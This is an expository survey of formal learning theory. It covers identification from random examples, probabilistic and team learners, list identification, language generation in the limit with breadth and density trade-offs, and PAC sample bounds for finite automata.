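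The learner can avoid the problem by choosing the first candidate on the list that lies within a certain margin of the observed frequencies. The margin has to shrink towards zero, but slowly enough that the sampling error eventually stays inside it, so that the true distribution always passes from some point on. Each earlier candidate that differs from the true distribution is wrong by some fixed amount, so it fails once the margin is small enough. There are only finitely many of these, so eventually they all fail. The strong law alone doesn't provide a suitable margin, because it doesn't specify how fast frequencies converge. Angluin used the law of the iterated logarithm, which gives the rate of convergence.

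No method of this kind covers all computable distributions. A program can't list all and only the programs that compute distributions, because one could use any such list to construct a computable distribution missing from it. Vitányi and Chater acknowledge that an earlier version of their paper claimed too much, and that other researchers responded by proving that the general problem, in which the data may be dependent, is unsolvable.

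Kapur and Bilardi (1992), in *Language Learning from Stochastic Input*, showed that knowing a lower bound on each string's probability is enough, so the learner doesn't need to know the full distribution. Suppose a program can list the languages in a family, decide which strings each one contains, and compute a positive lower bound on the probability of each string in each language. Then a learner can identify any language in the family with probability 1.

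One way to do this is to set a number of draws by which each string should have appeared. Suppose a string in some language has a probability of at least b. The learner calls the string overdue if it has not appeared after n draws and b is at least 3 ln(n)/n. For example, a string with b = 1% becomes overdue after about 2,300 draws. The learner guesses the first language on its list that contains all the examples and has no overdue strings among the first n possible strings.

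If the language is the true one, any given string is overdue at time n with probability at most 1/n³, so the chance that any of the n strings being examined is overdue is at most 1/n². These chances have a finite sum, so with probability 1 the learner wrongly rejects the true language only finitely many times. A wrong language earlier in the list either lacks a string that eventually appears or contains a string that never appears and so eventually becomes permanently overdue. The learner can therefore use the lower limits instead of tell-tale sets.

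### Children and exceptions

Vitányi and Chater (2017), in *Identification of Probabilities*, apply these results to children. English speakers say "I like singing", "I like to sing" and "I enjoy singing", but not "I enjoy to sing". A child who hears only correct sentences will never hear anyone reject the last one. Vitányi and Chater argue that innate grammar could hardly explain such an arbitrary exception, and that a learner can in principle discover it because the missing sentence would otherwise have appeared.

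They conclude that there is "no logical problem" in learning a language with exceptions from positive examples. This follows if the sentences are i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed) and the learner has a suitable list of candidate distributions. The assumptions are substantial, because the true distribution has to be on the list and the learner has to have unlimited time. This learner has to know a family of distributions in advance, much as Gold's learner had to know a family of languages.

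Real sentences also depend on one another. For dependent data, Vitányi and Chater prove a weaker result: the learner settles on a process that has the data as a typical outcome, but several processes may qualify. Their example is an endless sequence of a's. One process always produces only a's. Another produces only a's with probability 1/2, and otherwise produces a certain number of a's and then b's forever. An endless sequence of a's is a typical outcome of both, so the learner cannot determine which process produced it, however much data it sees.

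### How fast the error falls

Identification with probability 1 sets no limit on the number of draws. Kalavasis and colleagues therefore studied how quickly the probability of a wrong guess falls as the number of draws n grows. They found a sharp division, which applies to every family in which at least two languages share a string:

| Family and examples | Probability of a wrong guess after n draws |
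|---|---|
| Satisfies the tell-tale condition, positive examples only | Can fall almost exponentially, and never faster than exponentially |
| Fails the tell-tale condition, positive examples only | Does not tend to zero for every valid distribution, whatever the learner |
| Any family that can be put in a numbered list, positive and negative examples | Can fall exactly exponentially |

"Exactly exponentially" means that the error is at most C·e^(−cn) for some positive constants C and c. "Almost exponentially" means that cn in the exponent can be replaced by a function that grows slightly more slowly than n, such as n/log n.

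No learner can do better than an exponential rate. Suppose two languages share a string that has probability 1/2 under both. Then all n draws produce that string with probability 1/2ⁿ. When this happens, the learner cannot tell the languages apart, so for at least one of them it is wrong at least half the time.

To get close to this limit, Kalavasis and colleagues start with a learner that identifies the family from text. For any valid distribution there is some number t such that, with probability at least 6/7, the learner makes no errors once it has seen t draws. If we knew t, we could divide the sample into batches of t strings, run the learner separately on each batch, and choose the language it outputs for at least 5/7 of them. With B batches, the probability of failure is at most e^(−2B/49), which is below 1% for 113 batches.

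But t depends on the unknown distribution, so the actual method uses batches whose size grows slowly with n and is eventually large enough for any t. Larger batches mean fewer of them, so the rate is only almost exponential. If the learner also gets negative examples, it can use the labels to estimate a suitable batch size and reach an exactly exponential rate. Kalavasis and colleagues get the same rate from positive examples alone when the family has finitely many languages or contains only finite languages.

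Negative examples help directly with the initial-segment family. Suppose each draw comes with a correct label, and every string of a's has some positive probability. The learner guesses L∞ until it sees a string labeled "no", and after that it guesses the finite language that ends with the longest string labeled "yes". If the target is L₁₀, the learner is right once it has seen the string of ten a's and some longer string. Let q be the probability of the string of ten a's and w the total probability of all longer strings. The chance of error after n draws is at most (1 − q)ⁿ + (1 − w)ⁿ, which falls exponentially.

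Angluin's theorem alone does not prove the negative half of the division, because a learner can make infinitely many errors even though its chance of error tends to zero. For example, a learner that is wrong on the nth guess with probability 1/n, independently of its other guesses, will almost certainly be wrong infinitely often. Kalavasis and colleagues ruled this out for families that fail the tell-tale condition. Suppose a learner's chance of error eventually stayed clearly below 1/2 on every valid distribution. Dividing the sample into batches and taking a majority vote of the learner's guesses on them would then give a combined learner that, with probability 1, makes only finitely many errors. This contradicts a strengthened form of Angluin's theorem, so for every learner there is a distribution on which the chance of error keeps returning to about 1/2 or higher.

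Charikar and colleagues found the same division for learners that may make k guesses at a time, at least one of which must be right. Two guesses are enough for the initial-segment family, because the learner can always guess L∞ and the finite language that ends with the longest string seen so far. In general, k guesses are enough exactly when the family is a union of k families, each identifiable with a single guess.

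All these rates assume the data come from a language in the family. *Agnostic Language Identification and Generation* (2026) drops this assumption and requires the learner only to do nearly as well as the best language available. Near-exponential rates are still possible if some language in the family achieves the lowest possible error. Otherwise, learning can be arbitrarily slow. In the paper's example, each language records the answers to finitely many yes-or-no questions, but the data involve infinitely many questions. A language with more answers can always do a little better, so no language is best.

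### Why nobody can name a sample size

An exponential rate doesn't guarantee fast learning, because the constants C and c may be different for every distribution. Consider a family with only two languages, L₁ and L₂, and a learner that guesses L₁ until it sees aa. If the target is L₂ and aa has probability q, the learner is still wrong after n draws with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. This probability falls exponentially whether q is 1/2 or one in a million, but getting it below 1% takes seven draws in the first case and about 4.6 million in the second.

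Gold's model sets no deadline for learning, and random sampling doesn't provide one. Even for this family of two languages, no fixed number of draws is enough for every distribution. For any N, we can choose a distribution for L₂ in which aa has probability 1/(1,000N). With probability of about 99.9%, the first N draws are then all a, exactly as they would be if the target were L₁. Whatever a learner guesses after N copies of a, it will be wrong almost every time for one of the two languages.

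Some knowledge of the distribution solves this problem. Suppose a learner knows that the target is one of the finite languages in the initial-segment family, and that every string in the target has probability at least 1%. After 459 draws, there is at least a 99% chance that it has seen the longest string, so it can name the language and stop. *From Learning in the Limit to Stochastic Finite Learning* (Zeugmann, 2005) surveys similar methods for richer families. Under suitable restrictions on the distribution, a learner can with high confidence name any pattern language exactly from finitely many positive examples.

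## Does it help if the learner is allowed to fail some of the time?

In Pitt's model, an adversary still chooses the text, but without seeing the learner's coin flips. The learner must identify each target with probability at least p on every text for that target.

On the initial-segment family, the learner can toss a fair coin once to choose between the two strategies used with random examples. After heads it guesses L∞ forever, and after tails it guesses the finite language that ends with the longest string so far. It identifies each language in the family with probability 1/2, whereas no deterministic learner can identify them all. A biased coin would be worse. If it landed heads 70% of the time, the learner would identify each finite language with probability only 0.3.

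More examples don't reduce this chance of failure. In PAC learning, by contrast, δ is the chance of drawing an unrepresentative sample, and drawing more examples can make it as small as required. Repetition doesn't help Pitt's learner either, because choosing the best answer from several runs requires some way to check the answers. If twenty copies of the coin-tossing learner read a text for L₁₀, about ten will guess L∞ forever, and no example will contradict them.

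Even so, coin tosses and random examples make exactly the same families learnable with a given probability p. A learner can extract fair coin tosses from the order of random examples, and Charikar and colleagues also describe the reverse conversion. The learner tosses a coin until it lands heads. If the first heads comes on the jth toss, the learner treats the jth string of the text as a random draw. The first string then has probability 1/2, the second 1/4, and so on. Every string of the target language has a positive probability, so a method designed for random examples will work on these draws.

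### Coins and teams

Pitt's main theorem is about learning functions. The learner sees the values f(0), f(1), f(2) and so on, guesses a program for f after each one, and succeeds if it settles on a correct program. A learner with unlimited computing power could identify every computable function by enumeration, because the data eventually contradict every wrong guess, so the problem is hard only for learners that are themselves programs.

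If a function is zero from some point on, a learner can identify it by always guessing that the remaining values are all zero. If all programs are numbered, another learner can identify any function f for which f(0) is the number of a program that computes f, because the first value gives the answer. But Lenore and Manuel Blum proved that no deterministic learner can identify all the functions of both kinds. A learner that tosses a coin to choose between the two methods succeeds on each of these functions with probability at least 1/2.

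A team of two deterministic learners, one for each method, also covers both families. A team of n learners identifies a family if, for every target in it, at least one member succeeds, and nobody has to know which one. Pitt (1989), in *Probabilistic inductive inference*, showed that for functions, if p is greater than 1/(n + 1) and at most 1/n, a coin-tossing program can identify a family with probability at least p exactly when a team of n deterministic programs can.

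For any p above 1/2, n is 1, so a learner that has to succeed only 51% of the time can identify no more families than one that always succeeds. Lowering the requirement to 50% adds new families, lowering it further to 34% adds none, and lowering it to 1/3 adds more. Pitt's 1984 paper had already shown that every step from 1/n to 1/(n + 1) makes more families identifiable.

A learner that tosses coins can easily replace a team of n learners by picking one member at random and imitating it. Pitt used a tree of computations to do the reverse and replace a coin-tossing learner with a team. The tree for a given function branches at every coin toss, and each point in it holds the guess the learner would make after the tosses leading there. Each infinite path is one complete sequence of tosses. The learner settles on a guess along some paths and keeps changing its guess forever along others. A deterministic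 program can't examine infinite paths, but it can compute the tree to any finite depth.

Suppose a learner succeeds with probability 0.4, so the team needs two members. Let q be the probability that the learner settles on a guess, right or wrong.

1. The first member assumes that q is at most 2/3. It collects points in the tree where the learner seems to have settled, until their combined probability is at least 1/3. As it computes more of the tree, it corrects these probabilities and adds points if the total falls short. The collection eventually stops changing.
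2. If the assumption is right, the settled paths outside the collection have a total probability of at most 1/3. The paths that settle on a correct program have probability 0.4, so they can't all be outside, and at least one point in the collection carries a correct program.
3. The second member assumes that q is greater than 2/3 and collects points with a combined probability of at least 2/3. Again at most 1/3 is left outside.

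One of the two assumptions must be right, so one member ends up with a finite collection of programs that includes a correct one. It discards every program that has given a wrong value and merges the rest into a single program, which runs them side by side on each new input and returns the first answer. Some of the remaining programs may run forever on some inputs, but none gives a wrong answer, and the correct one always answers.

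The merging step works because the learner can use the data to rule out wrong answers. Once it knows that f(3) = 8, it can reject any program that gives another value for 3. It cannot use a text to reject a language that is too large, because that language also contains every string in the text.

### Why text changes the thresholds

Jain and Sharma (1996) found in *Computational Limits on Team Identification of Languages* that Pitt's equivalence fails for learning languages from text. Here, a grammar is any program that lists the strings of a language, and the learner is a program that has to settle on one correct grammar. Coin flips start to help the learner when the required success probability drops to 2/3, rather than 1/2.

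In one of Jain and Sharma's examples, each language contains three series of numbered clues about itself. At least two of the series are finite, and the largest number in each is the number of a correct grammar for the whole language. The third series may be misleading or endless. If three learners each follow a different series, always guessing the grammar with the largest number seen so far, at least two will succeed. A learner that picks a series at random therefore succeeds with probability at least 2/3, but Jain and Sharma prove that no deterministic program can identify this family of languages.

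A single learner could combine the three guesses into a majority grammar, which lists a string when at least two of them list it. Once the two reliable series are complete, the majority grammar is always correct. But if the third series is endless, the third guess keeps changing, and the majority grammar changes with it. The learner then goes through infinitely many correct grammars without settling on one.

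This problem disappears above 2/3. Suppose three members of a team of four must succeed. A single learner can combine the three members that have gone longest without changing their guesses. Eventually these are always the same three, with fixed guesses, and at most one of them is wrong. The learner then settles on a correct grammar by guessing one that generates exactly the strings generated by at least two of the three guesses. In a team of three where two must succeed, only two members are certain to settle. If all three do, one of the two that settled first may be wrong, and a majority vote can't resolve a disagreement between two members.

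The threshold therefore depends on how firmly the learner has to settle. Jain and Sharma (1995), in *On Aggregating Teams of Learning Machines*, compared several criteria. One learner can replace a team whenever the share of members that must succeed is above the threshold:

| Data | What a successful learner eventually does | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Values of a function | Settles on one correct program | 1/2 |
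| Informant | Settles on one correct grammar | 1/2 |
| Text | Settles on one correct grammar | 2/3 |
| Text | Uses at most two grammars, both correct | 5/6 |
| Text | Uses finitely many correct grammars, with no set limit | 1/2 |
| Text | Always gives a correct grammar, perhaps a new one each time | 1/2 |

The last row follows from the majority vote, which is correct whenever more than half of the team is. The threshold of 5/6, from *On Aggregating Teams of Learning Machines*, is higher even though the criterion is looser, because the team members may also alternate between two grammars, which makes the team harder to replace. If the members must each settle on one grammar and only their replacement may use two, a single learner can replace the team of three in the example. It takes the two members that have gone longest without a change and uses whichever of their grammars fits the text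 better so far. At least one is correct, and if the other is wrong, it eventually always fits worse. If both are correct, the learner may alternate between them forever.

Below 2/3, the pattern for a single final grammar becomes irregular. *Probabilistic Inductive Inference*, a survey by Ambainis, reports that the next gain comes at 5/8 and that the thresholds below it were still unknown. Team size also matters, even when the required share of successes is the same. A team of four with two successes can identify families that a team of two with one success can't, but a team of six with three successes is no better than the team of two. No team in which half the members must succeed can identify every family that a coin-flipping learner can identify with probability 1/2. The thresholds are also irregular for functions if the learner may make only one guess. They run through 2/3, 3/5, 4/7 and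 so on towards 1/2, then continue below it with 24/49 and 20/41. Finding every threshold between 12/25 and 1/2 took a proof of more than 100 pages.

Jain and Sharma suggest that the equivalence fails because a text has no negative examples, and they show that it holds with an informant, which supplies them. It also fails partly because no program can always tell whether two grammars describe the same language. A learner that could do so would replace all the correct majority grammars with a single one and settle on it.

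Charikar and colleagues let the learner be any function, so it can do this. After t examples, their deterministic learner works out what the coin-tossing learner would guess for each of the 2ᵗ possible sequences of tosses. It replaces each guess with the first name for that language on its list, then chooses the most common name. If the coin-tossing learner succeeds with probability above 1/2, more than half of these guesses eventually name the target, and the deterministic learner is right from then on. The threshold is therefore 1/2, as Kapur and Bilardi found for random examples, and no coin-tossing strategy for the initial-segment family can do better than the single toss described above.

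### Several guesses at once

Jain and Sharma concede that nobody may be able to tell which member of a team has succeeded, which "seems to rob team identification of any possible utility". In its defence, they give the example of a radio signal in an alien language. Each team member could reply in the language it has guessed, and contact would succeed if one of them was right. They admit that the other members' messages could interfere. The defence works only for tasks in which one right answer is useful even alongside several wrong ones.

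List identification, which Charikar and colleagues presented at the 2026 Conference on Learning Theory, gives a single learner the same allowance by letting it name k languages at a time. The condition for success is the same as with random examples: the family must split into k parts, each identifiable with one guess.

If the family splits in this way, the learner can run one method for each part and list all their guesses. The other direction uses a weaker version of tell-tale sets. If two guesses are enough, every language in the family has a finite set of strings such that any smaller language in the family containing the whole set has an ordinary tell-tale set of its own. We put all such smaller languages in the second part and everything else in the first. The finite sets work as ordinary tell-tale sets within the first part, and the languages in the second part have their own, so both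 parts are identifiable. In the initial-segment family, {a} is a suitable finite set for L∞. Every finite language contains a and has its own tell-tale set, so L∞ forms the first part and the finite languages form the second.

Some families need longer lists. Two guesses are enough for Shafer's family of sets that each lack one whole number, even if we add the set of all whole numbers, because one guess can always be that full set. If we also add every set that lacks exactly two numbers, the family splits into three identifiable parts, so three guesses are enough.

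Two guesses are not enough, because an adversary can exploit whichever guess the learner leaves out. It shows the numbers in order until the learner lists the full set. It then holds back some number i until the learner lists the set without i. If the full set has dropped off the list, the adversary reveals i and starts again. Otherwise it also holds back a second number j until the learner lists the set without i and j. The list then has room for only one of the two earlier guesses. If the full set is missing, the adversary reveals both numbers and starts again. If the set without i is missing, it reveals only j and continues from there. The final sequence is a text either for the full set or for a set without one number, and the learner drops that target from its list infinitely often. If the learner never lists the set that the adversary is waiting for, it fails on that set. Once the family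 includes every set that lacks finitely many numbers, no fixed list length is enough.

Lists also restore Pitt's steps for text if the learner can be any function. When a family splits into k learnable parts, a learner can choose a part at random and succeed with probability at least 1/k. Conversely, if a coin-tossing learner succeeds with probability above 1/(k + 1), then more than 1/(k + 1) of the coin sequences eventually lead to the target. The target must then be among the k most common guesses, because k + 1 languages can't each be the guess for more than 1/(k + 1) of the sequences. So for the family of sets that lack at most two numbers, the best guaranteed probability of success is exactly 1/3.

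In ordinary classification, allowing the learner a list of guesses adds nothing. The learner gets labelled examples and needs a classifier that makes few errors on new examples from the same source. If it has two candidates with error rates of 1% and 20%, it can test both on 500 fresh examples. The first will make about 5 mistakes and the second about 100, so the learner can keep just the first. A learner with a text for L₁₀ and the two guesses L₁₀ and L∞ can't use a test like this to choose between them, because every further example fits both. With labelled examples, it could rule out L∞ unless strings of more than ten a's were too rare to appear in the test, and in that case a classifier that wrongly accepted them would still make very few errors.

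## Can a learner produce new valid strings without identifying the language?

Gold's learner has to name the target language. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, kept his adversary and unlimited time but asked the learner to produce new strings instead. After each example, it outputs one string that should be in the target language but not among the examples so far. The learner generates in the limit if all its outputs are right from some point on. As in Gold's model, it gets no feedback on its outputs.

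Every language in the family has to be infinite, because a learner whose target is L₃ would run out of new strings after three examples. This rules out the initial-segment family, but a similar family of infinite languages is just as hard to identify. It contains the set {i, i + 1, i + 2, ...} for every integer i, together with the set of all integers. (We can write each integer as a string.) These half-lines form an infinite chain whose union is also in the family, so Gold's theorem applies. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) point out in *On Characterizations for Language Generation* that generating from this family is still easy. The learner adds 1 to the largest example so far, which gives a new integer that belongs to every language that fits the examples.

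### An algorithm for every countable family

Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that a single algorithm generates in the limit from every countable family of infinite languages, meaning any family whose languages we can put in a numbered list. The infinite regular languages and the infinite context-free languages are both such families, although no learner can identify either. The algorithm only needs a way to check whether a string belongs to a given language on the list.

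An obvious approach is to borrow identification by enumeration and generate from the first language on the list that contains all the examples. But the learner can get stuck on a larger language that comes before the target, and it may then output that language's extra strings forever. Smaller languages are safer, but an infinite family may have no smallest language that fits the examples. Kleinberg and Mullainathan therefore compare each language only with those before it. They call a language critical if it contains all the examples so far and is a subset of every earlier language on the list that also contains them. After t examples, the learner does the following:

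1. It finds the critical languages among the first t on the list.
2. It picks the critical language that comes last.
3. It outputs the first string in that language that is not among the examples.

Suppose the target is tenth on the list. Any of the nine earlier languages that lacks a string of the target is ruled out when such a string appears. Once all of these are ruled out, every earlier language that still fits contains the whole target, so the target is critical. When t is also at least 10, the learner picks either the target or a critical language further down the list. That later language is a subset of every earlier language that fits, including the target, so the output is valid in either case.

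No program can compare infinite languages in general, so the practical version of the algorithm compares them only on the first m strings and increases m until it finds something to output. *Characterizing Language Generation in the Limit* (2026) extends the theory to uncountable families. It also proves that if any learner can generate from a family, then a learner that ignores the order and repetition of the examples can too.

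### All integers, or all integers except one

One version of Shafer's family contains the set of all integers and, for each integer i, the set of all integers except i. No learner can identify this family, because the set of all integers has no tell-tale set. Any finite set of integers is also contained in infinitely many of the smaller languages. Charikar and colleagues show that an adversary can exploit this by holding back one number after another, much as it does when the learner may make two guesses.

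A learner can generate from this family by arranging the integers in the order 0, 1, −1, 2, −2, 3, −3 and so on. After each example, it skips the first number in this order that is missing from the examples and outputs the next missing number.

Suppose the target lacks 2 and the examples begin 1, 0, −2, 5, −1. After the first example, the learner skips 0 and outputs −1, which is valid. After each of the next three, it skips −1 and outputs 2, which is wrong. When −1 appears, 2 becomes the first missing number, so the learner skips it and outputs 3. Since 2 never appears, the learner always skips it from then on and makes no more mistakes.

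The same happens whichever number the target lacks, because only finitely many numbers come before the missing number in the order, and all of them eventually appear. If the target is the set of all integers, the number that the learner skips keeps changing, but its outputs are still valid because every unseen integer is in the language. The learner never has to decide whether a number is absent from the language or has not appeared yet.

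Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm leads to the same rule. If the list starts with the set of all integers and continues with the smaller languages in the order of the number they lack, the only critical languages at any time are the set of all integers and the language that lacks the first number not yet seen in the examples. Once the algorithm has gone far enough down the list to include the smaller of these two, it generates from that language.

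The rule depends on a complete text. Suppose the target lacks −1 and the adversary shows only even numbers. Once 0 has appeared, the learner always skips 1 and outputs −1. Kleinberg and Wei (2025), in *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration*, proved that generation is still possible for every countable family even if the adversary shows only an infinite part of the target. In this example, the learner can skip the first t missing numbers after t examples, so it soon skips −1 permanently.

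### Why full breadth is too much to ask

A learner can generate correctly and still produce very little of the language. For example, suppose a list of languages starts with the set of all positive whole numbers. The list also has a set Aₖ for each k ≥ 1, which contains the numbers from 1 to k and all multiples of 2ᵏ, so A₄ contains 1, 2, 3, 4, 16, 32, 48 and so on. The target is the first set, and the examples are 1, 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on. When the learner has seen the numbers from 1 to 4, the last critical language is A₄, and the learner outputs 16. After 5 it outputs 32. All its outputs are valid, but they include only 29 of the first billion numbers.

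Kleinberg and Mullainathan compared the invalid strings their algorithm produces early on to hallucination in language models. They compared its later narrowing to mode collapse, in which a generative model produces only a small part of the range of possible outputs. They asked whether every learner has to give up breadth to produce valid strings.

Kalavasis and colleagues studied learners that see random examples and return a generator, a program that can produce many different strings. The generator is consistent if everything it can produce is new and valid, and it has breadth if it can produce every string of the target that is not among the examples. They found that for most families, no learner achieves both with a probability that tends to 1 for every valid distribution. This holds for any family in which some languages have no tell-tale sets.

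The proof requires a way to decide whether a given generator can produce a given string. This is always possible for generators that produce one token at a time, as language models do, if each token takes a finite amount of computation, because a program can check whether each token in the string is possible after the ones before it. Kalavasis and colleagues later removed this requirement and showed that consistency and full breadth are possible together exactly when the family satisfies the tell-tale condition.

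For the integer family, full breadth would make identification possible. Suppose that, whichever language in the family is the target, a learner's generator can from some point on produce all the target's unseen strings and nothing else. After t examples, we check whether each of the first t integers is either an example or a possible output. If any integer is neither, we guess the language that lacks the first such integer. Otherwise, we guess the set of all integers. Eventually, only an integer missing from the target can fail the check, so our guesses settle on the target. But no learner can identify this family, so no such generator exists.

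The generator in this argument serves as an informant, since any number that it cannot produce and that is not an example must lie outside the language. With a real informant, breadth is possible for every countable family, because the learner can identify the language by enumeration and then generate from it. Kalavasis and colleagues see this as evidence that human feedback is valuable in training language models. The comparison is loose, because an informant eventually labels every string, while people can label only a tiny share of a model's possible outputs.

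### Partial breadth

On the integer family, a learner can come very close to full breadth by generating every unseen number except the first. The generator eventually covers the whole language if the target lacks a number, and omits one number at a time if the target is the set of all integers. Kalavasis and colleagues call this approximate breadth, meaning that the generator produces nothing invalid and misses only finitely many strings.

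Approximate breadth is possible exactly when a family satisfies a weaker form of the tell-tale condition. Each language L in the family must have a finite subset F such that any proper subset of L that is in the family and contains F lacks only finitely many strings of L. The half-lines fail this condition because each lacks infinitely many integers. The regular languages also fail it.

Charikar and Pabbaraju (2024), in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit*, derived the same condition from a different definition. Their learner may still produce finitely many invalid strings after the examples stop, and its earlier outputs count towards its coverage. On the integer family, a learner can meet this standard without looking at the examples by listing every integer in order, which produces at most one invalid string.

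| What the generator may get wrong | Families for which this is possible | All integers, or all but one | Half-lines and all integers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Those that satisfy the tell-tale condition | No | No |
| Finitely many strings, missing or invalid | Those that satisfy the weaker condition | Yes | No |
| Infinitely many missing, none invalid | Every countable family | Yes | Yes |
| None missing, infinitely many invalid | Every countable family | Yes | Yes |

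The last row is trivial, because a generator that can produce every possible string misses nothing. The row for finitely many errors depends on whether the generator may produce invalid strings. If it may, it can eventually stop changing. On the integer family, for example, a fixed generator that can produce every integer is wrong about at most one of them. Approximate breadth allows no invalid strings, so the generator may have to change forever. When the target is the set of all integers, the approximate learner keeps changing which integer it leaves out. Kalavasis and colleagues proved that if the generator must eventually stop changing, approximate breadth is as hard as identification. They also found the same obstacle for goals other than breadth. For example, without tell-tale sets, no learner can guarantee a generator that eventually has a strictly lower hallucination rate on the target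 than on every other language in the family.

A generator that misses infinitely many strings may miss 1% of the language or nearly all of it. *Density Measures for Language Generation* (Kleinberg and Wei, 2025) measures the difference by putting the target's strings in a fixed order and finding the share of the first N that the learner ever outputs. The lower density is the lowest level to which this share keeps returning as N grows. It is zero for the learner that outputs 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. No learner can guarantee more than 1/2, because the adversary can always show the earliest string that neither it nor the learner has produced. Kleinberg and Wei found an algorithm that guarantees 1/8 for every countable family, and later in 2025 they raised this to 1/2.

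This is compatible with the negative results because density counts everything the learner outputs over an endless run, as examples keep arriving. Someone who stops the run gets only what the learner can generate at that moment. In the family of sets Aₖ, the adversary can imitate thinner and thinner languages, and a learner that names the language it is generating from has to switch to each of them in case it is the target. Kleinberg and Wei showed that in some families such a learner can do no better than alternate forever between the whole language and vanishingly thin parts of it.

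A learner can also reach a density of 1/2 while outputting almost nothing from long stretches of the language. *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) and Kleinberg and Wei (2026), in *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation*, address this by measuring coverage within every sufficiently large region. If the strings lie along a line, the best guaranteed coverage can be anything from 0 to 1/2, depending on the target language and the family, and one learner can achieve the best value for every target. If the strings lie in a space of two or more dimensions, somewhat like the vectors language models use to represent text, a learner that achieves the best coverage for one target may have to accept less than the best for another.

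Other researchers let the learner produce invalid strings, or hallucinate, forever. *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (2026) also requires the learner to output the more important strings promptly. A learner that eventually stops making mistakes cannot guarantee this in general, but one that continues to make rare mistakes can. More hallucination does not always help, however. According to *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026), for every combination of density and hallucination rate there is a family of languages for which a learner can achieve that combination but cannot improve either figure, however much it gives up on the other.

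### How well this describes language models

Kleinberg and Mullainathan accept that real language models rely heavily on statistical patterns. They claim that generation does not require such patterns in principle, and their theorem supports this. They also extended the theorem to show that the learner can complete any given prompt, as long as every language in the family has arbitrarily long strings that begin with it.

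But the model sets a low standard for success. If the target were English, a learner could succeed by outputting "I am very tired", "I am very, very tired" and so on forever. Measuring density would reveal this learner's narrow range, but density depends on a chosen ordering of the strings and doesn't measure how often the learner produces each one.

The model also gives no useful sample size. Suppose one language contains a and all non-empty strings of b's, and another contains a and all non-empty strings of c's. Two distinct examples are enough for a learner to generate correctly. Kleinberg and Mullainathan found a similar bound for every finite family, and Charikar and Pabbaraju extended this to countable families, with a bound that depends on the target but not on the order of the examples. Their learner has to know which groups of languages have infinitely many strings in common, and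 they proved that it cannot find this out just by checking individual strings.

These bounds count distinct examples, though. As with identification, no fixed number of random draws is enough for every distribution, because every draw may be the string *a*. Any new string the learner outputs is then invalid for at least one of the two languages. Kalavasis and colleagues proved that the probability of an invalid output can fall exponentially with the number of draws for every countable family, but the constants depend on the unknown distribution. Most of this research also doesn't consider how much computation the learner needs, although *On Language Generation in the Limit with Bounded Memory* (2026) restricts how much the learner can remember.

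The model differs most from practice in drawing a strict line between strings that a generator can and can't produce. A neural language model normally gives every token a nonzero probability, so it can produce any string. By the definitions above, it has full breadth but is inconsistent, whether half of its outputs are invalid or only one in a trillion.

Kalavasis and colleagues compare their result with a 2024 result by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala, which uses probabilities instead. It applies to calibrated models, whose probabilities match the true frequencies. Under certain assumptions about the data, such a model must hallucinate at a rate at least roughly equal to the share of facts that appear only once in its training data. If that share is 5%, at least about one in twenty of its outputs will be hallucinations.

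## What does PAC learning ask, and why are finite automata still hard to learn?

PAC learning does not ask for the exact language. The learner only has to classify most of the strings it is likely to meet.

The learner receives two numbers, ε and δ, and strings drawn independently from a fixed distribution, each with its correct label. After finitely many examples it must stop and output a classifier. The classifier's error is the probability that it mislabels a new string from the same distribution. The learner succeeds if, with probability at least 1 − δ, this error is at most ε. If ε and δ are both 0.05, at least 95% of samples must lead to a classifier that labels at least 95% of new strings correctly.

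A single learner must do this for every target language in the family and every distribution of examples. For automata, Valiant's polynomial-time limit means that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of 1/ε, 1/δ, the number of states and the length of the strings.

Success on every distribution is easier than success against Gold's adversary. As Kearns and Valiant note in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, the same distribution supplies both the examples and the test. A string too rare to appear in the sample is usually also too rare to add much to the error. This is why PAC learning can set a deadline that Gold's model and Angluin's random examples could not.

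### Sixty examples for the initial-segment family

Suppose a learner for the initial-segment family accepts every string of a's up to the length of the longest positive example so far and rejects everything else. It never accepts a string outside the target, so its only errors are rejecting target strings longer than that example.

Let j be the greatest length for which the target's strings of length j or more have a total probability of at least ε. (If there is no such length, the whole target has a probability below ε and the learner can't make a large error.) Once one of these strings appears, the learner can be wrong only about strings longer than j, which have a total probability below ε. The chance that none appears in m draws is at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is less than e^(−εm). This is no more than δ if

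m ≥ (1/ε) ln(1/δ).

For ε = δ = 0.05, the learner needs about 60 examples (20 × ln 20). The number is the same for L₁₀ and L∞, and for every distribution. This doesn't contradict Gold's theorem, because the learner still guesses a finite language when the target is L∞.

In *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*, Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues apply the same argument to a rule with two measurements. A man has a "medium build" if he weighs between 150 and 185 pounds and is between 5'4" and 6'0" tall. On a graph of weight against height, this rule is a rectangle, and the learner guesses the smallest rectangle that contains all the positive examples. This guess may miss a strip of the true rectangle along each of its four sides, so the proof allows each strip an error of ε/4. The learner needs (4/ε) ln(4/δ) examples, or about 351 for the same ε and δ.

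### How many examples an automaton needs

For a finite family of languages, we can find a sufficient sample size just by counting the languages. Suppose the learner outputs any language in the family that agrees with all the labels. A language with an error above ε agrees with m random labels with probability less than (1 − ε)ᵐ. If the family has H members, the chance that any such bad language survives is therefore at most H × e^(−εm). This is no more than δ if

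m ≥ (1/ε)(ln H + ln(1/δ)).

A DFA with ten states and two input symbols has 20 transitions, each of which can lead to any of the ten states, so there are 10²⁰ possible transition functions. There are also 2¹⁰ ways to choose the accepting states. We can always number the start state 1, so there are at most 10²⁰ × 2¹⁰ machines, and fewer languages because many machines recognise the same one. The natural logarithm of 10²⁰ × 2¹⁰ is about 53, so 20 × (53 + 3), or about 1,120 labelled strings, are enough for ε = δ = 0.05. For a hundred states the same calculation gives only about 19,900 strings, because the sample size grows with the logarithm of the number of machines.

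For infinite families, Blumer and colleagues use the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. A family shatters a set of strings if, for every way of labelling those strings "yes" or "no", some language in the family agrees with all the labels. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set the family shatters, or infinity if there is no largest one.

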